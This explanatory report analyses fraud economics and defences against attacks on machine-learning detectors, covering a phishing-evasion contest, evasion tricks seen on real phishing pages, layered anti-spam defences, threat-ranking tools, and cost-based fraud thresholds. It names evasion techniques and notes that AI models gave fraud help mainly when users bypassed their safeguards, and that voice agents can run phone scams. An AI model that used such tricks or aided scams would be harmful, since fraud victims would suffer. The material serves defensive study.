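| 10,000 | 100 | $110 | $300 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | $20 | $300 |

Working by hand loses money because each victim costs the gang $300 and yields $200. The tool breaks even after about 5,300 attempts, and nearly all the revenue after that is profit. Doubling the cost of building the tool would only delay the break-even point to about 10,500 attempts. Adding $2 to the cost of every attempt, perhaps by requiring a new account each time, would make the fraud unprofitable at any scale. Spotting the tool's pattern after 3,000 attempts would also make the fraud unprofitable, leaving the gang with a loss of $4,300.

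In an exchange with Battista Biggio, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that if criminals used most published attacks on machine learning at scale, Sophos would block the attacks within hours and force the criminals to rewrite their tool. Biggio answered that his research had never aimed to beat a complete commercial product. An attack can therefore look cheap in a research paper and still be a bad investment, because the paper gives the cost of one success and a criminal needs thousands.

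Scams have both kinds of cost. According to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a scammer can reuse a successful story on other victims and in other countries with small changes, which spreads the cost of inventing it. But each victim still needs a separate conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which studies scams that trick a marketplace buyer or seller into paying a delivery fee, notes that a scammer who uses an AI model for these conversations still pays for the text of each one.

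A defender can use the condition to identify plausible attacks, but not to predict how many will happen. An attacker may ignore a profitable attack because another target pays better, and some attackers do not want money. The price of time also varies, since a skilled programmer with few job prospects may accept earnings that would not tempt one with a good salary.

### Queries and human time in an evasion contest

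Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries it needs, because queries are easy to count. Apruzzese and colleagues used data from a 2021 contest to show that this can be misleading. The organisers, who worked in machine learning security, gave contestants ten phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. Contestants had to rewrite each page's code so that the page looked the same in a browser but seven machine learning detectors all gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Contestants could see these probabilities and submit as many pages as they liked, but they could not look inside the detectors. The organisers ranked contestants by successful evasions and by how few queries they used, on a live public leaderboard.

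Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors in the 42 days available.

| Place | Queries | Team | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Unknown | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Unknown, probably using automation | 42 |

The winners used about half as many queries as the person working alone, but their attack took two people up to 42 days. That is 84 person-days against 12 for the lone contestant, or seven times as much human time (the paper reports eight). If a skilled person costs $400 a day, the winners spent an extra $28,800 on labour to save 288 queries. Their attack would be cheaper only if each query cost more than $100.

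These figures are upper limits, because nobody knows how many of those days the contestants spent working. The winners made their first submission on day 31. If they did no work before then, their upper limit is 22 person-days, which is still nearly twice the lone contestant's.

The contest's scoring also influenced how people attacked. The winners said they had first planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing, since the leader reached 343 only on day 41 and the winners submitted nine successful pages seven hours later. They still think the top two teams would probably have used more queries without the leaderboard. A criminal has no leaderboard and cares about the number of queries only if they cost money or attract attention. Against a system that allowed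 unlimited trials, the fourth team's automated attack might have been the cheapest.

To estimate human effort, Apruzzese and colleagues suggest measuring how long it took to write an attack's code, which version-control records partly show. They admit that this measure is imperfect, since it leaves out the years of experience that let someone guess the right approach at once. With that experience, an attack can take very little effort. In a related contest in 2020, defenders submitted malware detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malicious files and wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless ones. The best detector stopped 77% of the altered malware that attackers then sent, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector simply by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

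### Cheap tricks on real phishing pages

A contest shows what skilled people can do, but criminals may not make the same effort. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for the records of its phishing detector, which examines images of web pages for signs such as a familiar logo or a login form.

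The researchers looked at pages imitating the 40 sites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector had failed to classify 9,174 pages confidently and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade the detector. The pages they set aside had been hard to classify for other reasons, such as a new logo or a background that kept changing.

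| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The total is more than 100 because some pages used several tricks. Most of the tricks prevent software from reading the text in an image, which phishers have been doing for decades. Anyone with an image editor could manage them in minutes. Tuning a page against this detector would be much slower, because an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

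Apruzzese and colleagues caution that they cannot prove how any of these pages were made. A page that looks like guesswork may be the output of an optimisation algorithm, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The sample also contains only pages that made the detector unsure, so it excludes any that fooled the detector completely. The researchers chose the 100 pages by eye, which favours visible changes over subtle ones.

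The study therefore doesn't show how rare sophisticated attacks are, but it does show that cheap ones are in use and at least sometimes work, which is enough to affect the estimate. A defender should work out the cost of the cheapest route through the whole system, because a criminal who can get the same result by blurring a logo has no reason to spend $50,000 attacking the model.

### Facebook's four layers

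A defender can make the cheapest route more expensive by putting several different obstacles along it. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers of defence that a spammer has to get past on Facebook.

| Layer | What it looks for | What it costs the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Scripts and bots | Rapid trial and error becomes difficult |
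| Access | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens | Convincing accounts take money or effort to obtain |
| Activity | Unusual speed, volume or contacts | Posts have to go out slowly or from more accounts |
| Application | Forbidden content, such as nudity or hate speech | The post itself needs a disguise |

Research papers usually study attacks on content classifiers like the one in the last layer, and assume that the attacker can send as many trial posts as needed. Facebook's automation layer is meant to prevent this. Spammers can't easily avoid the earlier layers by posting less, because they need a great many posts to make a living, and bulk posting doesn't look like ordinary use.

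Facebook also makes it hard for spammers to learn from failure. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they have to try changing the account, the timing and the content. A separate part of the system chooses the response, which might be a ban, a test to prove that the user is human, or nothing for the moment. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times. The layers also share information. For example, if an account looks suspicious but not enough to block, Facebook may reduce the number of posts it can make.

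In the simplest case these costs multiply. If each of the four layers independently let through half of all attempts, one post in 16 would appear, and each would cost the spammer 16 times as much as a single attempt. But real layers overlap. Somebody who hijacks a long-established account may get past several of them at once because the account looks normal. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much each layer stops or what spammers pay to get past it, so their account explains how layers raise costs but not by how much.

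### Ranking threats with FRAME

Few organisations have time to study every known attack this closely. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a largely automated way to decide which ones deserve attention. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it with one kind of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. The software then gives each attack on its list a score from 0 to 10:

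score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact.

Feasibility comes from answers about how easily the attacker could do what the attack requires, such as sending inputs, seeing the model's scores or collecting similar training data. FRAME turns the answers into numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies those that matter for the attack, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. The success rate is an average from published experiments, with more weight on those that resemble the system in question. Impact reflects how badly the owner says the attack would hurt. An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.75 would therefore score 5.4. (Some attacks can happen both digitally and physically, in which case FRAME combines the two likelihoods.)

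One test system was a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, and the imagined attacker posed as a buyer. Submitting variations of a review and watching which ones rose up the page scored highest, at 5.98. Practising on a home-made copy of the model came next, at 5.59. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and stealing a copy of the model scored 2.68.

Shapira and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the owner retrained the model on manipulated reviews. Based on published results, they estimated that the two highest-scoring attacks would succeed 30% of the time after retraining. They multiplied those attacks' scores by 0.3, which moved both to the bottom of the five. But the original scores already included a success rate. If an attack worked 80% of the time before retraining and 30% afterwards, its score should fall to 37.5% of the original, not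 30%. Multiplying by 0.3 exaggerates the benefit of retraining unless the attack always succeeded before.

The evaluation of FRAME covered six working systems, including an email malware detector and a satellite control system. The systems' owners generally agreed with its top five threats, and three outside experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the owners and experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinions, which makes agreement more likely. Nobody compared the rankings with actual attacks on the systems.

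The scores also leave out most of what determines whether an attack is profitable. The questionnaire has no questions about the attacker's gain, spending or working hours, and the experts asked for one about the number of queries. The success rates come from academic papers, 56% of them about computer vision, so they omit simple tricks that no academic has tested. Because the feasibility scale is relative, even a very secure system will have an attack with a feasibility of 1. A score of 6 is therefore not a probability, and an organisation cannot convert it into dollars. FRAME is more useful as a checklist. An organisation can pick the leading threats from it, add the crude tricks it sees in its own records, and apply the profit condition to each.

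### Why the estimates go stale

An estimate made this way depends on current prices, and the price of AI is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

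The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a lower rate of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At either rate, an estimate of an attacker's AI costs would soon be out of date. However, Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and nobody has shown that the cost of persuading a victim falls at the same rate as the cost of answering a science question.

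AI is also only part of an attacker's costs. Suppose a scam conversation costs $1 in AI use and 50 cents in accounts and phone numbers, and has an expected gain of $1, so it loses money. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total cost falls from $1.50 to about 58 cents and the scam becomes profitable. However cheap AI gets, the total can't fall below the 50 cents for accounts and phone numbers. If a defender raised that cost to $1, the scam would be unprofitable again and would stay so even if AI became cheaper still. Defences that depend on the attacker needing skilled labour are likely to lose effectiveness much faster.

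### What has happened to fraud so far

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that Americans reported $20.9 billion of losses to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. These figures do not measure what criminals spend. Reported losses can rise because there are more attempts, because each success brings in more, or because more victims report the crime. The figures also do not separate out fraud that used AI.

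In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of Americans, 17% also said they had been scammed out of money. That so many attempts produce so few successes suggests that an attempt costs very little, but a single poll can't show whether the cost has fallen. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (2026) compared polls from June and September and found no detectable increase in the share of adults affected. The June poll was taken around the release of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, so the comparison is some evidence against a sudden jump in incidents. However, three months is a short time, and a poll could easily miss a small rise.

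The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 published reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so part of the increase may come from greater attention to the subject.

Researchers can test directly how much AI models could help a fraudster. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), co-written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, found in February that text models gave only limited useful information unless the user used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the test measured advice, while a scammer's main saving may be in labour. *I Do Intend to Deliver* notes that researchers have already built voice agents that carry out common phone scams from start to finish.

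AI is forecast to take over this labour soon, but it has not yet done so. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines scams in which criminals build a romantic relationship with a victim and then recommend a fake investment. Most of the work is gaining the victim's trust through weeks of conversation, which suits a language model well, and the study concludes that automation appears imminent. It adds that automation could be delayed because the gangs already make large profits and may be unable to reorganise quickly. Many of them also use forced labour, according to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, so replacing workers with AI may save them less than it would save a business that pays wages.

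An organisation can keep its own estimate current without settling this argument. It can date each of the attacker's costs, recalculate the AI costs every quarter, and compare the result with the number of attempts in its logs. If attempts keep rising when the defence should make them unprofitable, the attackers have probably found a cheaper method than the one in the estimate.

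## Setting the threshold for each transaction

Most fraud systems give each order or payment a risk score. The simplest way to act on the score is to block or investigate cases above a threshold and pass the rest. A higher threshold lets more fraud through but stops fewer honest customers, so an organisation applies its tolerance for fraud by setting the threshold. This means weighing the same costs as when choosing a defence, but for one case at a time.

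### From a cost table to a threshold

The standard method comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A system can stop a case or pass it, and the case can be fraudulent or honest, which makes four possible outcomes. The organisation writes down the cost of each and picks the decision with the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, it should stop a case when

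p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN),

where p is the probability of fraud, C_FP is the cost of stopping an honest case and C_FN is the cost of passing a fraudulent one. If these costs are $10 and $90, the threshold is 10%, so the organisation should stop a case that is 85% likely to be honest. If correct decisions do have costs, C_FP becomes the extra cost of stopping an honest case instead of passing it, and C_FN the extra cost of passing a fraudulent case instead of stopping it. Only the ratio between them matters.

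For card payments, the costs depend on the amount. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% on an honest one. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, a $500 payment above 5.5% and a $5,000 payment above 2.3%. Each payment has its own threshold, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) makes the same point for any problem where costs vary from case to case.

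*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the similar example of a €1,000 bank transfer with a 10% probability of fraud. Letting it through has an expected loss of €100, while handling it as fraud costs €10, so the bank should stop it. The example leaves out friction. If stopping an honest transfer also cost €20 in goodwill, stopping this one would have an expected cost of €28, still much less than €100.

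Elkan warns that people often measure the four costs from different starting points. For example, a well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a table that listed costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of cash whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is the profit the bank would have made by lending.

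This mistake distorts the totals but leaves the threshold at one in six, or 17%. Counting the profit twice, as a gain from lending and again as a cost of refusing, would raise the threshold to 29%. Elkan advises recording every outcome as a gain or loss compared with the bank's position before it decided.

Security teams also have to decide which alarms are worth acting on. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, an early attempt to bring costs into network security, Lee, Fan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cost. Damage cost is the harm an attack does if nobody stops it. Response cost is the staff time and disruption of acting on an alarm. Operating cost is the computing needed to monitor traffic. They scored damage and response in points because they thought converting everything to dollars would be misleading. An outsider taking full control of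 a machine scored 100 for damage and 60 for response, while a simple scan for weak points scored 2 and 5. A team should therefore respond to the takeover but only log the scan. Card issuers used similar reasoning when they authorised suspicious payments that were smaller than the cost of investigating them.

Lee and colleagues tested this rule on traffic from a simulated military network. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 points, and perfect detection with sensible responses would have cost 24,046. Models cost between 27,105 and 28,255 points when they responded to every attack they detected, and between 24,646 and 25,776 when they responded only if the damage was greater than the response cost. Running checks with low operating costs first, and costlier ones only on connections that remained doubtful, also reduced operating costs by 57% to 79%.

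The points were the researchers' estimates, and the saving depends on how common scans are. The rule also treats the detector's output as certain. That was reasonable in this test, where the models were wrong less than 0.2% of the time, but fraud models are rarely that reliable.

### Amazon's rule for reviewing orders

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to an investigator. The decision rule comes from a table of profits, in which v is the price of the order, m is the profit margin and d is the share of the price that the shop loses if the order is fraudulent. An investigation costs c. Friction, f, is the cost, such as a coupon or lost future business, of upsetting an honest customer with an investigation.

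| | Honest order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | vm | −vd |
| Review | −c − f | −c |

If s is the probability of fraud, passing the order earns (1 − s)vm − svd on average, and reviewing it earns −c − (1 − s)f. (The paper's own line for the profit from reviewing counts c twice for fraudulent orders, but its final answer agrees with the table.) Passing is better when

s < (vm + c + f)/(v(m + d) + f).

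This is Elkan's threshold again, where reviewing an honest order instead of passing it costs vm + c + f, and passing a fraudulent order instead of reviewing it costs vd − c.

The table's assumption that the shop earns nothing from an honest order it reviews is also questionable, because many customers will wait a few hours for their shoes. If the shop always keeps the sale, the entry for reviewing an honest order should be vm − c − f, and the limit becomes (c + f)/(vd + f). The next table compares the two limits when a review costs $3 and friction costs $20.

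| Seller | Price | Limit if review loses the sale | Limit if the sale survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low margin (m = 0.1, d = 0.9) | $50 | 40% | 35% |
| Low margin | $500 | 14% | 5% |
| Low margin | $5,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| High margin (m = 0.9, d = 0.1) | $50 | 97% | 92% |
| High margin | $500 | 91% | 33% |

The high-margin seller, like the software company in the earlier example, can accept far more risk. For the low-margin seller, the assumption about lost sales matters most on expensive orders. Passing a $500 order with a 10% probability of fraud earns nothing on average, since the expected profit and the expected loss are both $45. Reviewing it loses $21 if the review drives the customer away and earns $24 if the customer stays.

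Butler and colleagues reject the simpler idea of reviewing orders whose price multiplied by fraud probability is high, because the shop would then investigate nearly every expensive order and delay honest customers. They are right if a review always loses the sale, as they assume, and the low-margin seller's limit then never falls below 10%, however high the price. But if all honest customers still buy after a review, the limit keeps falling as the price rises, and very expensive orders are nearly always worth reviewing. Real shops are somewhere in between. If 80% of honest customers still buy after a review, the limit for the $500 order is about 7%. Before using the formula, a shop should check its own records for the percentage of honest customers who still buy.

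A shop can also refuse an order without reviewing it. Suppose that refusing an honest customer costs the same $20 in friction, that honest customers still complete their purchases after review, and that reviewers are always right. Review is then better than refusal when the expected profit on the sale, (1 − s)vm, exceeds the $3 cost of the review. The low-margin seller should pass a $500 order if the probability of fraud is below 5%, refuse it above 94%, and review it in between. For a $50 order, review is best only between 35% and 40%, and for orders below about $47 it is never best.

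### Scores as probabilities

All these limits require a calibrated score, one that the shop can read as a probability. Many models rank orders correctly by risk but produce scores that are not probabilities. If 40% of the orders that score 0.14 are fraudulent, the shop cannot use that score to apply a 14% limit.

A common cause of inaccurate probabilities is that developers, because fraud is rare, often discard honest cases until half of the remaining training examples are fraudulent. The model's scores are then correct only if half of all real orders are fraudulent. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. If a model trained this way gives an order a 90% probability of fraud, but only one in 1,000 real orders is fraudulent, the true probability is about 0.9%. He recommends leaving the training data unchanged and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities.

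The same formula can adjust scores when the fraud rate changes. If fraud rises from 1% to 2% of orders, an order that scored 10% should now score about 18%. This assumes that fraudulent orders still look the way they used to, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to change them. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, lists as an unsolved problem that a score well calibrated on past data can be wrong on this week's orders by an unknown amount.

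Another approach is to try many thresholds on recent cases whose outcomes are known, add up the costs at each, and keep the one with the lowest total. This does not require calibrated scores. In *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues compared this method with choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a popular measure of accuracy that ignores the difference in cost between missed attacks and false alarms. On five security datasets, choosing by cost cut costs by an average of 49%. The saving depends on the cost ratios they assumed, but it suggests that a team can save a lot by changing only the threshold of the model it already has.

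A threshold chosen without regard to cost can be worse than having no model. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, tested a model on 118,108 online transactions, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. He set the threshold to flag about 0.15% of honest transactions, and 86% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. But he assumed that a false alarm costs 13 times as much as a missed fraud, so flagging reduces the total cost only if more than 92.9% of flags are correct. Counting each missed fraud as one unit, the model cost 5,393 units at this threshold, compared with 4,064 for flagging nothing. A much stricter threshold, which flagged 241 transactions, reduced the cost to 3,977 units, about 2% less than flagging nothing.

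That verdict depends almost entirely on the number 13, which is also the ratio of false declines to card fraud that software vendors often quote. No single ratio suits every seller. With Butler and colleagues' table and the costs above, wrongly reviewing the low-margin seller's $500 order costs $73, while missing a fraud costs $447, about six times as much. For the high-margin seller's $50 order, a wrong review costs $68 and a missed fraud costs $2, so the wrong review costs 34 times as much.

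### When there are too few reviewers

The formulas also assume that a reviewer is available whenever a review is worthwhile. Suppose a low-margin shop receives these three orders and has time to review only one. The last column uses the same costs as before and assumes that reviewing an order does not lose the sale.

| Price | Probability of fraud | Average gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | $16 |
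| $500 | 10% | $24 |
| $2,000 | 5% | $68 |

The shop should review the $2,000 order, even though it is the least suspicious. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that a team should rank its cases by expected payoff and work down the list, even if it does not know how many it will finish. If a less valuable case is ahead of a more valuable one, swapping them cannot reduce the expected total payoff, because the team is at least as likely to reach the earlier position. They also found that models trained to get the top of this ranking right earned more than ordinary classifiers, whose training gives equal weight to cases that nobody will have time to review.

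A shortage of reviewers raises the effective cost of a review. If each review displaces another that would have gained $20, then c is $23 instead of $3, and the threshold for a $500 order rises from about 5% to 9%. The threshold should therefore be higher on busy days than on quiet ones. Amazon's system calculates a range of models in advance, some suited to many investigations and some to few, so that managers can switch between them when staffing changes.

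Analysts also have to be on duty at the right time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst reaches it in time. With one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst reached them. Scheduling the same staff hours to match the daily pattern of payments cut this to 2%. With a full team, the fixed rule did better than one that took account of the queue, but it lost this advantage when the team was halved.

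The simulation closely matched the share of stolen money that Brazilian banks recovered in 2025, but not the share in early 2026. Zeimarani and colleagues also had to assume a value for the cost of blocking a legitimate payment. The staffing result is probably more reliable than the exact comparison between rules, because it depends on little more than payments peaking at certain hours.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tested a policy that approved European card payments, blocked them or sent them to staff for review. Staff had to review 46% of payments on average, but in at least one simulated hour in 20 they had to review all of them. A manager who hired for the average workload would often be short of staff.

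### Fraudsters who stay just below the threshold

Fraudsters adapt to a fixed threshold. According to Butler and colleagues, fraudsters test a system until something gets through, so fraudulent orders tend to gather just below the limit. Amazon's system therefore gives the most weight to orders near the limit when it learns from orders with known outcomes. It can also gradually forget old patterns. In an artificial test, a reliable risk signal and a useless one suddenly swapped roles. The system's losses jumped and then fell again, while a non-adaptive model's losses stayed high. Butler and colleagues also report lower fraud losses at Amazon after the system's introduction, but give no amount.

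A limit that depends on price creates another opening. On Butler and colleagues' assumption, a thief who splits a $500 purchase into ten $50 orders faces a limit of 40% instead of 14%. A shop can close this gap by adding together recent orders from the same card, address or device before it applies the limit. (It can also train the model to resist altered inputs, which has costs of its own.)

### Learning about refused orders

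To keep its threshold up to date, a shop needs to know which of its decisions were right. It usually learns that it approved a fraudulent order from a chargeback within days or weeks, but it never finds out whether an order it refused was fraudulent. As Tax and colleagues point out, it has only a suspicion. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) warns that the false-positive rate a company measures can therefore differ from the real one. A shop that records every refused order as fraud will measure no false positives, and its next model will learn to refuse the same honest customers.

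Choosing which claims to investigate causes a similar problem. Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that they can learn the wrong signs of fraud as a result. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, so that investigators sometimes check claims the model rates as low-risk.

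For refused orders, the usual remedy is a holdout, the small random sample of approvals described earlier. Suppose the low-margin shop would refuse 5,000 $100 orders a month but approves 2% of them, or 100 orders, as a holdout. If 40 turn out to be fraudulent, it loses $3,600. It earns $600 on the other 60 and avoids $1,200 in friction costs, so the holdout costs $1,800 a month.

For that price, the shop learns that about 40% of its refused orders are fraudulent, give or take 10 percentage points. With these costs, refusing a $100 order is right if the probability of fraud is above 25%, so the shop's refusals are justified on average. If only 15 of the 100 orders had been fraudulent, the shop would have learned that its refusals were costing it about $60,000 a month. Quadrupling the sample would halve the margin of error but quadruple the cost, which is hardly worthwhile when the answer is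 already clear.

A shop can reduce the cost by sampling unevenly. Tax and colleagues suggest approving more of the cases where a mistake would be cheap or the model is unsure. The shop then has to correct for this when it analyses the results. If it approves one in 20 borderline orders and one in 200 of the riskiest, it should count each borderline outcome 20 times and each of the riskiest 200 times.

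Attackers can exploit a holdout too. If the shop approves 2% of the orders it would otherwise refuse and a successful fraud earns $200, each attempt earns an average of $4, so an attacker who spends less than that per attempt would profit from the holdout alone. The shop should limit how many of these orders it approves for any one card, device or address.

If approving suspicious orders is too risky, a company can estimate its false positives by matching refused orders with approved ones that have similar scores. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) reports acceptable errors with this method on real fraud data. The estimate may be wrong if refused orders differ from approved ones in ways the data do not record.

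Staff can also check a random sample of the cases the system decides automatically. Deng studied how many checks a company needs before it can trust automatic approval. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of automatically approved payments are fraudulent, it needs at least 149 random checks with no fraud among them. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs at least 2,995 such checks.

These checks use the same staff that automation is meant to free. Deng measured the share of a set of online payments that people had to review, including these checks.

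| Share of payments checked at random | Total share reviewed by people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few checks, the company lacks the evidence to automate and has to review more cases by hand, but too many checks take up time themselves. The best rate differed for other datasets, so 10% is not a general rule.

Deng proves that even a perfect sample of past payments cannot guarantee today's fraud rate without an assumption about how fast it changes, because the payments whose outcomes are still unknown could all be honest or all be fraudulent. The system could handle 84% of the online payments automatically if the risk was assumed not to change, but more cautious assumptions lowered that share. Allowing for the risk to rise each day by 1% of the company's limit reduced it to 53%, and allowing for 2.5% reduced it to 5%.

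### Payments too small to review

Human review may never be worthwhile for very small payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studied purchases by AI agents, programs that can choose and pay for services without asking a person each time. The median payment in the data was $0.007. If a human review costs $1, reviewing a payment of that size costs about 143 times its value.

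One paper tested a set of fraud detectors on simulated purchases modelled on real ones. The total cost, including missed fraud, was 7.2 times the value of the payments protected, or about $130 for $18 of payments. (The paper also gives the cost as $138, which does not match its ratio.) Even with reviews at 10 cents each, the cost was 1.3 times the value of the payments, though the result changes for larger payments.

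| Median payment | Total cost as a multiple of payments protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near 5 cents, though their figures suggest it is closer to 6 cents. But this is only the point at which detection costs less than the total value of all payments. A company should compare the cost with the value of the fraud it prevents, which is normally a small part of that total. A $1 review of a 50-cent payment cannot pay for itself, even if the payment is certainly fraudulent, unless it also prevents later losses. For a $5 payment, the probability of fraud would have to be above 20%, before counting any friction.

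The detectors were also weak. They did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud, including simple overcharging, because honest prices varied almost as much as dishonest ones. The detectors caught 26% of attacks when tuned to flag 1% of honest traffic for review, and 69% when tuned to flag 20%. The simulation was based on real payments from six agents, one of which made 82% of them, so the typical payment may be quite different elsewhere.

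Srivastava and Paul conclude that people should review agents instead of individual payments, and only once enough evidence has built up. When an agent has a 10% chance of being involved in fraud, a $1 review is worthwhile only if it protects more than $10, which is over 1,400 median-sized payments.

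## Deciding whether to harden the model

A good threshold does not help if a thief can lower an order's fraud score. If changing the email address and device cuts the score from 60% to 5%, the shop will approve the order at almost any sensible threshold. One response is to use a robust model, which is trained to keep giving correct outputs when an attacker alters its inputs. The usual method is adversarial training. For each training example, software looks for the alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the correct output despite it.

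The main drawbacks of a robust model are that it is more expensive to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that robust training can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. A company that retrains its model every quarter pays this each time. Accuracy usually falls because the model has to give up clues that are useful but easy to fake. For example, fraudsters may favour a certain email provider, but they can switch to another in minutes.

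### How much accuracy to give up

Raff and colleagues compare the average cost of errors for the two models. The ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and robust training lowers accuracy by z. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and their equation has the robust model handle attacks as well as it handles any other input. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model gets (1 − p)(1 − A) + p of its inputs wrong, while the robust model gets 1 − A + z wrong. These are equal when

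z = pA.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. This margin is small because robust training helps with one input in 100 but makes the model slightly worse on all of them.

Errors on attacks often cost more than other errors. A bank that lends to the wrong honest applicant may recover some of the money in court, but a fraudster will probably have moved it abroad. If an error on an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the most accuracy worth giving up is

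z = prA/(1 − p + pr).

(The paper's general equation omits a z from one term but gives this result once corrected.) The table shows the limit in percentage points for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack errors cost 10 times as much | Attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
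| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

When attacks are rare, the limit depends almost entirely on p multiplied by r, so a company whose estimate of either is wrong by a factor of ten will get a limit that is wrong by nearly as much. p includes only inputs that somebody has altered to fool the model. A thief who types in a stolen card number without trying to fool the model is committing fraud, but this doesn't count towards p, and an ordinary model can learn to catch it.

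The formula favours robust models because it assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks succeeded, the limit in the first example would fall from 0.95 points to about 0.28.

Raff and colleagues' formula implies that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is accurate, although they say the opposite. The limit rises with A, because a robust model that makes few mistakes on ordinary inputs will also make few on attacks.

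To include the cost of training, let d be the extra training cost per prediction, divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The limit then becomes

z = (prA − d)/(1 − p + pr).

Raff and colleagues' printed equation for this case has a sign error. It subtracts the cost of attacks that fool the robust model instead of adding it, but their solution for equal error costs is correct.

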